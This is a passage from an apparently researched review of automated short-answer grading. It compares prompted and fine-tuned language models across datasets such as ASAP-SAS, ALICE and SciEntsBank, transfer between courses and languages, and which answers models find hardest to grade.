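Earlier studies of ASAP-SAS also disagree about how useful examples in the prompt are. Seuti and Ray Choudhury cite one in which prompts with examples beat prompts with intermediate reasoning steps by 0.08 QWK. Hardy cites another in which adding more examples improved none of the GPT models and made several worse. It probably matters which questions the examples come from. Five examples can cover at most half of ASAP-SAS's ten questions and a tiny fraction of SciEntsBank's. For the remaining questions, the model sees only graded answers to other questions.

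A teacher with a new question has no marked answers to it, so any marked examples must come from older questions or another course. Seuti and Ray Choudhury tested an extreme case by taking the examples from a different dataset. The table shows the relative change in QWK.

| Source of examples | Answers to grade | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP-SAS | CSEE | −13.4% | −9.0% | −17.0% |
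| ASAP 2.0 essays | ASAP-AES essays | −5.3% | +9.4% | −96.2% |
| CSEE | ASAP-AES essays | −2.8% | +12.5% | −95.5% |
| ASAP-AES essays | Short-answer group | −13.2% | −75.5% | −47.2% |

(The paper's appendix assigns Llama's drops of 95.5% and 47.2% to different pairs of datasets, so it is uncertain which transfers caused them.)

The first row comes closest to testing short-answer grading, but CSEE consists of letters and compositions written in English by Chinese high-school students. Seuti and Ray Choudhury classify it as short-answer but acknowledge that it resembles essay writing. None of the four rows clearly shows what happens when examples from one short-answer course are used for another.

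Different scales may explain some of the larger drops. A score of 3 is the maximum on some ASAP-SAS questions but a poor result on CSEE, which goes up to 16. The essays in ASAP-AES use several scales, with maximums as high as 60. Each prompt states the range for the new answer, but a model that imitates the examples may still give scores that are far too low. Converting the examples' scores to the new scale would test this explanation. Without that test, it is unclear whether Llama's near-total drop in performance occurred because it couldn't judge unfamiliar writing or only because it didn't change scales.

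Each transfer also used only one random draw of five examples. When Seuti and Ray Choudhury varied the draw on ASAP-AES, QWK barely changed (standard deviations of about 0.005 to 0.011). But those examples came from ASAP-AES itself, and QWK might vary more when the examples come from a different dataset.

### Model type and training in 890 results

Hardy's meta-analysis covers eight studies of the ten ASAP-SAS questions. Hardy found 75 papers that tested pretrained models on the dataset, but 65 didn't report QWK for all ten questions. Hardy suspects that many researchers left out weak results.

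Hardy finds that decoders agree less with human markers than encoders do. Decoders, such as the GPT models, process text from left to right and predict the next token. Encoders, such as BERT, use the words on both sides of each position. Hardy describes the gap of 0.37 as "a substantial difference in agreement with humans" but warns readers to rely only on its direction.

Hardy's estimate of −0.39 on the Fisher-transformed scale converts to a QWK difference of −0.37 only for a grader that starts at 0, so −0.37 overstates the difference for a typical grader. An encoder with a QWK of 0.75 has a transformed value of 0.97. Subtracting 0.39 leaves 0.58, which corresponds to a QWK of 0.52, a drop of a little over 0.2.

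Training is a bigger problem for this comparison.

| Type of model | Fine-tuned results | Prompted results |
|---|---|---|
| BERT and related models | 320 | 0 |
| Decoders | 80 | 490 |

No study prompted an encoder, so only the 80 results from fine-tuned decoders help to separate the effect of model type from the effect of training method. Hardy's statistical model adjusts for training method, but it can't fully make up for the lack of results from prompted encoders. One study supplies 360 of the 490 prompted results, with a median QWK of 0.45. When Hardy removed that study and another with doubtful results, eight of nine alternative analyses no longer showed a significant disadvantage for decoders.

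ALICE provides a better comparison because Sun and colleagues fine-tuned both encoders and decoders. On unseen questions, the best decoder had an overall macro-F1 of 69.5 and the best encoder 62.2. The decoders were larger, so this doesn't prove that their design is better, but it is evidence against decoders being inherently bad at grading. Much of the difference in Hardy's data probably comes from fine-tuning.

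Fine-tuning also has an unusual advantage on ASAP-SAS, where a model can train on about 1,700 marked answers to the same question it will grade. Hardy reports that the best result from prompting GPT-4 was below the baseline from the original 2012 competition. That result is weak evidence of how prompting compares with fine-tuning on a new question, for which a fine-tuned model would have no such answers.

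### Why an easy question for people can be hard for a model

Reading questions were harder for the models than science questions in Hardy's analysis. The estimated effect of −0.21 on the transformed scale would lower a QWK of 0.75 to about 0.64. In Question 7, for example, students read a story, name one trait of a character called Rose and give a detail that supports it. The two human markers had a QWK of 0.968, compared with 0.734 for the best model and 0.495 for GPT-4.

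Some students wrote that Rose was "frustrated" or "helping". The markers gave these answers no credit because they describe a passing emotion or an action rather than a lasting trait. Hardy found that language models often accepted them. Adding the full story, more detailed instructions or a request to reason first to the prompt made little difference, although Hardy calls this evidence anecdotal.

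Markers can agree almost perfectly on a question because they share an understanding of a word in its rubric, such as "trait". A model that uses the word more loosely will make the same mistake on many answers. When a rubric is vague, two markers can disagree while a fine-tuned model does well, because it can learn the average of their interpretations.

Questions that are hard for people to grade could still be harder or easier than average for models. With only ten questions, Hardy's 95% interval for the effect of human agreement runs from −0.27 to 0.28, which is wide enough to include a fairly strong relationship in either direction.

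### Prompting and fine-tuning on the same new questions

Prompting and fine-tuning can also be compared directly on 22 ALICE questions that were new to both. GPT-5-mini's overall performance was within a few points of the best fine-tuned model's, but smaller open models did far worse without training. The fine-tuned scores for Mistral and Llama come from the paper on rubric spans.

| Model | Prompted, macro-F1 | Fine-tuned on other questions, macro-F1 |
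|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 47.5 | 68.9 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 45.1 | 67.2 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 58.2 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.6 | – |

Fine-tuning on answers to other questions raises the two smaller models' scores by more than 20 points, which is strong evidence that some of what a grader learns transfers to new questions. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model beats a model ten times its size that was not fine-tuned. Some of the gain may come from learning how ALICE's rubrics are written and how strictly its markers apply them, which would help less in another course.

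Results in the 2026 competition were similar, with smaller differences for commercial models. RETUYT-INCO's plain Gemini prompt placed fourth of eight on unseen questions with two labels. In WSE Research's trial run, reported in the *Proceedings of the 21st Workshop on Innovative Use of NLP*, the fine-tuned Qwen model beat a prompted Gemini 3 Flash by only 0.021 QWK. Open-source models with simple zero-shot prompts are "at best middling graders", according to another entry in the same volume. A school that can't send student answers to a commercial service therefore has more reason to fine-tune.

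Most of the models in these studies are older or smaller than the strongest ones in use in December 2026. Kortemeyer tested GPT-4 in 2023, and Hardy's data include GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. The most recent models tested, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, are both smaller, cheaper versions.

Newer models will probably narrow the gap with fine-tuned models, but perhaps not on every task. With the full prompt, GPT-5-mini scored 5.5 points higher than GPT-4o-mini on ALICE's overall performance and 23 points higher on knowledge elements, but 0.8 points lower on skills. A model that is better at science won't necessarily grade better if it applies the terms "contradictory" or "trait" differently from the human graders.

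## Transfer between courses, datasets and languages

Fine-tuning on most of ALICE's questions raised two models' scores on the remaining ones by more than 20 points. But those remaining questions came from the same project as the training questions and used the same style of rubric and the same scale. When a school installs a ready-made grader, most of these similarities to the training data are missing.

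### What changes with the course

Suppose a university physics course in Brazil uses a grader trained on English school tests, including the bulb question. Six things may differ between those tests and the course.

| Change | What it could look like |
|---|---|
| Subject | The questions are about heat, so "gap" and "loop" no longer earn marks. |
| Students | Undergraduates write three sentences where schoolchildren wrote ten words. |
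| Marking habits | The new teacher gives Cleo no credit for a right outcome with a wrong reason. |
| Number of levels | The scale runs from 0 to 4, so a 2 means half marks instead of full marks. |
| Rubric style | The rubric lists points to add up instead of describing each level. |
| Language | Students write "não há caminho para a corrente" instead of "no path for the current". |

Experiments rarely change just one of these, but Gurin Schleifer and colleagues came close to changing only the students. They fine-tuned BERT classifiers on 669 students' answers to two biology questions and tested them on answers from 152 students two years later, with the same rubric and the same expert marker. On average, the classifiers still agreed with the expert better than GPT-5.2, GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.5 did with ten marked examples per criterion in the prompt. A trained grader can therefore remain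 useful for a new year group, though these two groups had similar backgrounds. All 669 earlier students were in the training data, so there is no score on unseen answers from that group to show how much the classifiers' agreement with the expert fell.

In the Mohler dataset, two people graded the same answers and the first gave about half a point more on average, a difference due to marking habits alone. A program that copied the first marker perfectly would be too generous by the same amount in a course graded by the second. Giving the program a few of the second marker's grades might correct this, but improving its knowledge of computer science would not.

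### The ASAG2024 benchmark

In 2024, Meyer and colleagues compared seven methods on ASAG2024, their collection of seven English datasets with about 19,000 answers and grades rescaled to a 0–1 range. The table shows six of the methods. Lower figures are better, because they are weighted root-mean-square errors (wRMSE), which give each part of the grading scale equal weight.

| Dataset | Always the mean grade | Text similarity | BART-SAF | Prometheus 2 | Llama 3, 8B | GPT-4o |
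|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beetle | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| CU-NLP (language processing) | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| DigiKlausur (machine learning) | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Mohler | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| SAF | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| SciEntsBank | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Stita (statistics) | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
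| Mean | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.27 |

Meyer and colleagues tested two fine-tuned graders from other developers, BART-SAF and Prometheus 2. On average, both did worse than a program that ignores the answer and predicts the mean grade. GPT-4o, given a simple prompt and no marked answers, had the lowest error. In *Focusing on Students, not Machines*, the thesis that introduced the benchmark, Breuer and Meyer (2024) conclude that specialised graders have limited ability to generalise to new questions.

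The table is weaker evidence for that than it looks. BART-SAF is named after the SAF dataset and was presumably trained on it, yet its error on SAF was 0.47, worse than the 0.41 from predicting the mean grade. If it was trained on SAF, poor transfer can't explain that result. Prometheus 2 is an open model trained to evaluate the output of other language models, not to grade students. Neither model is a good stand-in for a grader trained on thousands of marked answers from several courses.

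The mean grade is also an easy baseline to beat under this measure. Beetle and SciEntsBank have four equally spaced grades in this collection (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1), each with a quarter of the weight. A program that gave every answer half marks would have an error of √((0.5² + 0.17² + 0.17² + 0.5²) / 4) = 0.37 on both. Llama 3's errors were 0.37 and 0.38, so its small lead over the mean grade is weak evidence that it can grade.

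Later studies have tested other graders on datasets from this collection, but those described below use different measures, so their scores can't be added to the table. In 2026, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned models on marked student answers from three English datasets and tested them on three other datasets. The design that transferred best beat the same models without fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons.

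### One pass over the whole rubric

The design is called RUSPAN. It aims to handle any rubric, as rubric retrieval does, without a separate pass through the model for every level. For Ben's answer to the bulb question, it works like this:

1. The program joins the question, the sample solution, Ben's answer, the descriptions of all three levels and an instruction to grade into one text.
2. A pretrained language model processes this text once and produces a list of numbers for every token. The program keeps the list at the end of each level's description, **r**<sub>*k*</sub>, and the list at the very end of the text, **z**.
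3. The program combines **z** with each **r**<sub>*k*</sub>. One version puts the two lists end to end, another subtracts one from the other, and a third (CONDIFF) does both. A fourth version uses **r**<sub>*k*</sub> alone.
4. A shared scoring layer turns each combination into a single number. Softmax converts the three numbers into probabilities, and the most probable level becomes the score.

The same layer scores every level, so a question with four levels produces four numbers. In most versions, the program also has **z**, which can include information from both the answer and the whole rubric. Answer-rubric alignment, the earlier one-pass method, represents the answer with numbers that the model computes before it processes the rubric.

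Sun and colleagues first trained and tested RUSPAN on each dataset separately. The table gives macro-F1 for Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The RUSPAN figures are the best results from its four versions.

| Test set | Classification, 3B | Retrieval, 3B | RUSPAN, 3B | Classification, 8B | RUSPAN, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP-SAS, UA | – | 78.1 | 80.7 | – | 79.4 |
| ISTUDIO, UA | 87.5 | 87.8 | 88.9 | 88.8 | 89.8 |
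| PT-ASAG, UA | 67.7 | 66.4 | 70.7 | 65.6 | 69.9 |
| ALICE, UQ | 64.6 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 67.2 | 69.6 |
| Beetle, UQ | 66.0 | 69.5 | 69.7 | 66.3 | 70.5 |
| SciEntsBank, UQ | 70.8 | 71.3 | 72.5 | 68.6 | 75.1 |
| SciEntsBank, UD | 67.8 | 72.3 | 71.8 | 68.3 | 74.1 |

At 3 billion parameters, RUSPAN is about as accurate as retrieval, doing better on some datasets and three points worse on ALICE. It grades much faster than retrieval and slightly slower than a plain classifier.

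With 8 billion parameters, its best version beats classification by an average of 4.0 points over the six test sets where both ran, while the average lead across all four versions is 2.1 points. The smaller figure is the fairer guide because a school would have to pick a version before seeing the test results.

On SciEntsBank, each of the three Llama models now has scores on new questions and new subjects that differ by no more than about a point. Mistral's gap is larger, with best scores of 76.2 on new questions and 72.4 on new subjects. A new science topic from the same series of school tests seems to add little difficulty once a grader has no marked answers to the question. The students' ages, the labels and the marking rules are the same in both sets, so these scores don't show how well a grader would do on a new course.

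### Keeping the levels apart

Llama and Mistral process text from left to right, using attention to compute each token's numbers from all the tokens before it. The numbers for the bulb rubric's top level therefore depend on Ben's answer and the two lower levels, while those for the bottom level depend on neither of the other levels.

A model that trains mostly on three-level rubrics may come to treat the third description as the one for a complete answer. This does no harm if every rubric has the same pattern, but on a four-level rubric the third description is for an answer that still lacks something.

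To prevent this, Sun and colleagues block attention between the levels, so each description can attend to the question, the sample solution and the student's answer, but not to any other description. They also drop **z**, because the end of the text would mix all the levels again. The model still processes everything in one pass.

With the mask alone, the order of the level descriptions can still affect their scores, because language models number the positions of their tokens and later descriptions get higher numbers. If the question, solution and answer take up 200 tokens and each description takes up 20, four descriptions start at positions 201, 221, 241 and 261. A second change restarts the numbering so that every description starts at position 201, right after the answer. The order of the levels then has no effect on their scores.

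The mask also stops the model from using the description of level 1 to work out what level 2 requires, which is a problem if a teacher describes level 2 "as for level 1, but with a reason". Sun and colleagues acknowledge that separating the levels may remove useful information when they are related.

### From English to German and Portuguese

For the transfer test, Sun and colleagues trained each model on about 26,000 English answers from ASAP-SAS, SciEntsBank and Beetle combined. The table gives macro-F1 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The transfer scores, except the prompted ones, are averages of three training runs.

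| Method | ISTUDIO (English, three levels) | ALICE (German, three levels) | PT-ASAG (Portuguese, four levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 49.1 | 55.3 | 36.4 |
| Trained to write out the score | 71.2 | 39.6 | 35.1 |
| RUSPAN | 66.5 | 53.9 | 41.3 |
| RUSPAN with mask | 70.7 | 54.8 | 46.9 |
| RUSPAN with mask and restarted numbering | 71.3 | 56.7 | 48.2 |
| RUSPAN trained on the target dataset | 89.8 | 69.6 | 69.9 |

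The best transferred grader is between 13 and 22 points worse than one trained on the target dataset, but these drops aren't directly comparable. On ALICE, even the grader trained on German data had no marked answers to the test questions, so the drop of 12.9 points comes from moving to another language and project. On ISTUDIO and PT-ASAG, the graders trained on the target data had marked answers to the test questions, so the drops of 18.5 and 21.7 points also include the usual loss on new questions.

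That loss was about 7 points for the best rubric-retrieval model on ALICE. If it were the same on the other two datasets, the remaining drops would be about 11 points for ISTUDIO, 13 for ALICE and 15 for PT-ASAG. On this very rough estimate, most of the remaining drop comes from changing datasets, even within English, and changing the language adds only a few points.

A test outside education also suggests that a change of language may not be a major obstacle. Sun and colleagues trained RUSPAN to decide whether German and French comments supported or opposed a political proposal. The 3-billion-parameter model reached a macro-F1 of about 85 on Italian comments, but the study had no model trained on Italian for comparison. The task and the two labels also stayed the same, which is rarely true when a grader is used on another course.

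How much the English training helped also depended on the target. Compared with prompting the same Llama model, it added 22 points on ISTUDIO and 12 on PT-ASAG but only 1.4 on ALICE. In the team's earlier ALICE experiments, a prompted Llama of the same size scored 45.1, so the wording of the prompt may matter more on this dataset than the training. For Mistral on Portuguese, prompting beat every trained version. Training a model to write out the score was the riskiest choice. It worked as well as RUSPAN on English answers but left Llama 16 points worse on German answers than it was without any training.

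The next table shows how much the mask and the restarted numbering together changed RUSPAN's scores.

| Model | ISTUDIO | ALICE | PT-ASAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | +1.8 | −6.5 | +12.5 |
| Llama, 3B | +2.6 | −0.6 | +11.5 |
| Mistral, 7B | −0.4 | +4.2 | +12.0 |
| Llama, 8B | +4.8 | +2.8 | +6.9 |
| Average | +2.2 | 0.0 | +10.7 |

The gain from masking is large only on PT-ASAG, where both the language and the usual number of levels change. ALICE also has a new language but keeps three levels, and its average gain is zero. This fits the explanation that the unmasked model learns patterns in the order and number of levels, which mislead it on a different scale. An unfamiliar language may make this worse, because a model that extracts less from the level descriptions would rely more on their order. Rubric retrieval, which scores each level separately, also supports the explanation. At 3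 billion parameters, it reached 47.3 on PT-ASAG, against 46.3 for the masked RUSPAN and 34.8 for the unmasked one.

Two details make the explanation less certain. Some ASAP-SAS questions have four levels, so the training data did include such scales. The two versions compared in the transfer test also differ in more than the mask, because the unmasked one, CONDIFF, uses **z**, while the masked one uses only the descriptions. Running the fourth version of RUSPAN, which also ignores **z**, without a mask would show how much each change contributes to the gain.

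The transfer scores are probably somewhat optimistic. Sun and colleagues chose two rounds of training because that worked best on the supposedly unseen datasets. The machine-written rubrics for ISTUDIO and PT-ASAG also drew on up to ten marked answers per level, possibly 180 answers for ISTUDIO's six questions and 320 for PT-ASAG's eight. Only ALICE came with rubrics from its own project, so its score of 56.7 is the best guide for a school that has a rubric but no marked answers.

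The ISTUDIO and PT-ASAG results are also imprecise because they cover so few questions. Under the clustering formula and the correlation of 0.05 assumed earlier, each test set is equivalent to little more than 100 independent answers, so plain accuracy has a margin of error of about nine points.

### Training on several subjects at once

Because accuracy drops so much when a model is transferred without any newly marked answers, several teams have looked for ways to make better use of a small number of them. One is to share training data between subjects while allowing for their differences. For example, "the motor runs" and "the motor works" mean the same thing in a question about circuits, but "runs" and "works" are not synonyms in general.

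Saha, Foltz and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Multi-Domain Learning for Automatic Short Answer Grading*, train one general scorer on all subjects and a separate scorer for each subject. Each compares the student's answer with the reference answer and gives every label a number. For an answer *x* in subject *d*, the program adds the two sets of numbers and converts them into probabilities:

*P*(*x*) = softmax(*S*<sub>*d*</sub>(*x*) + *S*<sub>general</sub>(*x*))

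This resembles the 2013 ETS system, which kept general and subject-specific copies of each feature, but here a neural network learns the features.

A grader that combined a general scorer with separate scorers for each subject had a macro-F1 of 67.0 on about 87,000 answers from psychology, sociology, communications, government and criminology. The general scorer alone had 65.3, and the separate scorers alone had 65.7. On SciEntsBank's unseen answers with the original three labels, the combined grader had 71.1, the general scorer 67.1 and the separate scorers 69.0.

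These gains are modest given how many answers had to be marked. The five subjects had between 10,000 and 15,000 training answers each, compared with 70 to 828 for SciEntsBank's modules. All the test answers were to questions seen in training. Only the general scorer could be used in a completely new subject, and Saha and colleagues did not test it on one.

Training normally switched subjects after every small batch of answers. In a side experiment that finished training on one subject before starting the next, macro-F1 over all five subjects fell from 67.0 to 58.7, because each new subject worsened the results on earlier ones. A department that adapts last year's model to a new course should therefore keep the old version for the old course.

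### Learning to grade before meeting the question

In *Cross-prompt Pre-finetuning of Language Models for Short Answer Scoring*, Funayama, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2025) trained models on existing questions, then on a few marked answers to a new one. A developer could do the first stage, called pre-finetuning, and share only the model, so a new school wouldn't need access to other schools' student answers.

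The data were Japanese high-school students' answers to reading questions, scored separately on several criteria per question. The first stage used 42,240 scored answers covering 88 criteria from 28 questions. The second used 10 to 200 answers for each of 21 criteria from six other questions.

With 10 marked answers, the first stage raised BERT's QWK by about 0.25. Over much of the range, it halved the number of marked answers BERT needed to reach the same agreement. With 200 answers, the first stage made no significant difference.

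The gain appeared only when the input included the rubric's key phrases, which are examples of wording that earns marks. Without them, the first stage slightly lowered agreement, because BERT had no way to connect the old questions with the new one. Key phrases also did not help without the first stage. They are identical for every answer to a question, so they give a model trained on one question no information about which answers deserve more marks. The model has to train on many questions to learn that answers resembling the key phrases tend to score well.

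The number of criteria also mattered more than the number of answers. When Funayama and colleagues kept the first stage at 1,600 answers but spread them over more criteria, from 1 to 64, agreement on the new questions rose. A developer with a fixed marking budget should therefore collect a few answers to each of many questions. The same 1,600 answers did not help a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, so this approach has limits for larger models.

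With the full first stage and no marked answers to the new questions, that Llama model's QWK rose from 0.08 to 0.63, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's from 0.29 to 0.71. The QWK between two professional graders was 0.87. Adding ten marked answers to the prompt made little difference. However, Zhao, Silva and Poulsen (2025) found in *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders* that examples improved accuracy, especially when a program selected relevant ones.

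Training on marked answers closed most of the remaining gap. When Funayama and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Llama model on all 21 new criteria together, with 50 answers for each, its QWK reached 0.85. If each question's 50 answers were marked on all its criteria, a teacher would have to mark 300 answers for a six-question exam.

The old and new questions share a language, a type of task and a scoring system, so the results are evidence about new questions more than new courses. Shared reading passages probably didn't inflate the results, because the target questions and the others seem to come from tests in different years. The codes of the six target questions all begin with Y14, and those of the others begin with Y15 or Y16.

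### When a similar question has the opposite answer

Last year's exam often contains a question similar to a new one. Agarwal, Moghimi and Haudek (2025), in *AI-Enabled grading with near-domain data for scaling feedback with human-level accuracy*, tested how much such questions help with grading. Undergraduates explained how a mutation that creates a premature stop signal in a gene affects copying the DNA, transcribing it into RNA and translating the RNA into protein. The team trained BERT on 1,430 answers about copying, continued training it on some of the answers about transcription, and then did the same with translation.

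On transcription, accuracy reached 90% with about 105 marked answers, close to the 91.2% of a fresh BERT model trained on all 1,430. On translation, it reached 82.6% with about 35, compared with 82.8% for the fresh model. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 77.8% on translation with one sample answer per label in its prompt.

Without any marked answers to the new question, the earlier training barely helped. Accuracy on transcription was 58.4%, only three points higher than labelling every answer as correct would achieve. For translation, the paper reports about 21% in its text but 66.4% in one of its tables. The higher figure equals the share of correct answers in the test set, so it may come from a model that labelled every answer as correct.

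Agarwal and colleagues convincingly explain the lower figure. The mutation has no effect on copying or transcription, but it does affect translation. A model trained on the first two questions learns to reward "no effect", which is wrong for the third. The rewired bulb question poses the same problem, but here the students are real. BERT received only the student's answer, without the question or a reference answer, so it could not detect the change until it trained on some marked answers.

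The experiment doesn't show how much the earlier questions contributed to the later success, because it compared the model with a fresh one trained on all the answers. A fresh model trained on the same 35 answers might also have done well. Using questions from earlier years, as proposed, is also harder than the test, because the students would be different and perhaps the markers too. In the test, all three questions came from one assignment and the same population of students answered them.

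### Fitting a curve to fifteen grades

A simpler method needs no fine-tuning at all. Desmarais, Bakhtiari and colleagues, in *Short answer grading with sentence similarity and a few given grades*, use a pretrained model to measure the similarity *s* between each student's answer and the reference answer. A teacher grades 15 answers, spread evenly from the least to the most similar. Every other answer gets a weighted average of those grades *h*<sub>*i*</sub>, in which answers with a similar *s* count most:

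grade(*s*) = Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>*h*<sub>*i*</sub> / Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>, where *w*<sub>*i*</sub> = exp(−(*s* − *s*<sub>*i*</sub>)² / 2σ²)

The setting σ controls how quickly the weights fall, and the team used 0.046. Suppose a new answer has a similarity of 0.70, and the teacher gave 3, 5 and 5 points to answers with similarities of 0.65, 0.72 and 0.85. Their weights are about 0.55, 0.91 and 0.005, so the new answer gets 4.2 points.

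Each question has its own curve, so the method adjusts to how strictly the teacher marks that question. On the Mohler data, its typical error (RMSE) was 0.717 points out of 5, slightly below the 0.732 of the best fine-tuned model in the comparison. With 23 graded answers per question, the error was close to 0.60.

The method is less good at telling answers apart. Its grades had a correlation of 0.55 with the human grades, compared with 0.78 and 0.90 for two fine-tuned models. Desmarais and colleagues reasonably object that correlation is unreliable when nearly everyone gets full marks. But in that case, the average of the teacher's 15 grades might also predict many of the other grades well, and they don't report how accurate it was. The method also always gives the same grade to two answers with the same similarity, even if one is Ben's correct paraphrase and the other is Cleo's wrong explanation.

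### The marking that the headline figures leave out

Two of these teams used additional marked answers to the new question to decide when to stop training or which version of the model to keep, so someone had to mark more answers than were used for training.

| Approach | Answers for training | Further answers for choosing the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-finetuning, BERT (Funayama and colleagues) | 10 | 50 | QWK about 0.25 higher than without the first stage |
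| Pre-finetuning, Llama 8B (Funayama and colleagues) | 50 per criterion | 50 per criterion | QWK 0.85; human graders 0.87 |
| Similar question, transcription (Agarwal and colleagues) | about 105 | 429 | 90% accuracy; 91.2% with 1,430 answers |
| Similar question, translation (Agarwal and colleagues) | about 35 | 429 | 82.6% accuracy; 82.8% with 1,430 answers |
| Similarity curve (Desmarais and colleagues) | 15 | none reported | RMSE 0.717; best fine-tuned model 0.732 |

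BERT with pre-finetuning therefore actually requires 60 marked answers, which is manageable in a lecture course of 300. For the translation question, the number is about 464, more than the whole course could supply. A school could instead use its old questions to fix the length of training in advance, and mark only the 10 or 35 answers. The results might then be worse than those in the table, because a model trained on so few answers can quickly start to fit their exact wording. In a class of 30, even the 15 grades needed for the similarity curve would mean marking half the answers.

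## Errors along the grade scale, and whether models know when they are wrong

A macro-F1 of 70 can come from a grader that makes mistakes evenly across the grade scale, or from one that grades clearly good and clearly bad answers well but does badly on those in between. Most graders are closer to the second kind. A teacher who plans to check some of the marks needs to know which ones are likely to be wrong.

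### Why half-right answers are hardest to grade

In their paper on rubric spans, Sun and colleagues compare F1 at each grade level. On ALICE, SciEntsBank and Beetle, which they describe as roughly balanced, every method had its lowest F1 on the middle level. On PT-ASAG, the Portuguese dataset, every method did far worse on the top level than on level 0, the most common, because the top level is rare, making up only about 13% of the training answers.

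Some of the errors on middle grades come from simple arithmetic. The bulb rubric requires two ideas, the outcome and the reason. Suppose a grader is right 90% of the time about whether an answer contains each idea, and human graders have given each grade to 100 answers.

| | Graded 0 | Graded 1 | Graded 2 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human level 0 | 81 | 18 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Human level 1 | 9 | 82 | 9 | 0.75 |
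| Human level 2 | 1 | 18 | 81 | 0.85 |

This grader correctly gives half-right answers a 1 as often as it grades other answers correctly. But it also gives a 1 to 36 answers that should have received a 0 or a 2, because misjudging one idea turns either grade into a 1.

Real rubrics are harder than this because neighbouring levels overlap. Sun and colleagues point out that a higher level in ALICE may require X and Y, while the level below requires X or Y. The lower description then lists what a half-right answer contains but not what it lacks.

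Cleo's answer, "It goes out because the battery is flat", is hard to grade because it has the form of a complete answer, with an outcome and a reason, but contains a mistake. To give it 1 point, a grader has to accept one half and reject the other. A real answer to ALICE's solar-cell question is just as hard to grade. The student wrote, in German, that the more the angle differs, the more the readings differ. This earned the middle level, presumably because it is a "the more… the more" statement about the angle, although it leaves out which way the readings change.

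Partially correct answers are relatively rare even in the "balanced" datasets, which may add to the problem. By the SemEval label counts, they make up only about a quarter of the training data in SciEntsBank and Beetle, a smaller share than either of the other two levels.

The method makes some difference. RUSPAN, which scores all the rubric levels in one pass, had the best or nearly the best F1 on the middle level in all three datasets, and the best on PT-ASAG's top two levels. Sun and colleagues ran this comparison only with models of 1 and 3 billion parameters.

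Models trained to write out the score did worse on the higher levels than the other methods did. The paper attributes this to the order of the rubric, which always lists the highest level last. The evidence for this is thin. The main example is Beetle's middle level, where F1 was 0.27 for written scores and 0.53 for RUSPAN, but the middle level isn't last in the list. The low F1 could still fit the explanation, since a model that chose the last level too often would give that level to some answers that belong in the middle. But because the highest level is always last, the experiment can't separate the effect of a level's position from the effect of its rank. Listing the levels in descending order would separate them.

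### Placing models and answers on one scale

F1 by level still treats all the answers at a level alike. Cong and colleagues estimate how hard each individual answer is to grade. They had 17 open models, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, choose among the five SemEval labels for answers from SciEntsBank and Beetle. They then fitted the item response model from the section on prompting, with one extra term:

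*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ<sub>*i*</sub> − *b*<sub>*j*</sub> + *u*<sub>*iq*</sub>)))

As before, θ is the model's ability and *b* is the answer's difficulty. The new term, *u*<sub>*iq*</sub>, is how much better or worse model *i* does on question *q* than its general ability predicts. A model that would otherwise have a 62% chance of grading an answer correctly has a 38% chance if it misinterprets the question and *u* is −1. Without this term, one misinterpreted question would lower the estimate of the model's general ability and raise the estimated difficulty of the answers.

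The fitting procedure finds the values that best explain which models graded which answers correctly, with a penalty for extreme values. An answer that only the most able models grade correctly gets a high *b*.

To check the estimates, Cong and colleagues split the models at random into two groups and estimated every answer's difficulty once with each group. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.79 on both datasets, so answers that are hard for some models tend to be hard for others too. This limits how much a school can gain by having several models vote, because they will often make the same mistake.

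Accuracy fell sharply on the hardest fifth of the answers. On SciEntsBank, Gemma-3-12B graded 16.6% of them correctly and Llama-3.1-8B graded 2.1%, while random guessing among the five labels would get 20%. Low accuracy is expected here because the hardest fifth consists, by construction, of answers that most of the models got wrong. The differences between models are more informative. On Beetle, OpenChat-3.5 graded 67.2% of the second-hardest fifth correctly, while Llama was already near zero. Models whose accuracy fell more steeply on one dataset also tended to fall more steeply on the other, with a correlation of 0.84.

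Some of the "hardest" answers are probably mislabelled. If the human label is wrong, the method counts every model that grades the answer correctly as mistaken, and so assigns the answer a high difficulty. The SemEval labels contain errors of this kind, like the Beetle student who correctly blamed a gap in the circuit and got the label "contradictory". A teacher could re-mark a sample of the hardest fifth to find out how common these errors are.

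The team also looked for properties of an answer that go with difficulty. These are the Pearson correlations:

| Property of the student's answer | SciEntsBank | Beetle |
|---|---|---|
| The reference answer implies it, according to an entailment model | −0.30 | −0.26 |
| The reference answer contradicts it, according to the same model | +0.21 | +0.14 |
| Share of the reference answer's two-word sequences that it contains | −0.25 | −0.15 |
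| Similarity in meaning to the reference answer | −0.20 | −0.19 |
| Average distance from the five most similar student answers | +0.21 | +0.21 |
| Length | −0.01 | +0.05 |

Ben's answer is hard to grade by nearly every measure. It is correct, but it shares few words with the reference answer, and few classmates would phrase it the same way. Answer length hardly matters. None of the correlations is strong, and the largest accounts for only about 9% of the variation in difficulty (0.30² = 0.09). The distance from other students' answers could still be useful, because a program can calculate it before anyone has marked any answers.

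As answers got harder, the models' mistakes also became less random. They increasingly gave the label "partially correct, incomplete" to answers of every other kind, including correct and irrelevant ones, and often labelled hard partially correct answers as correct. Cong and colleagues suggest, but did not test, splitting the decision into steps, such as checking whether the answer is on topic, whether any of it is right, whether it contradicts the reference and whether anything is missing.

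### Finer labels and altered answers

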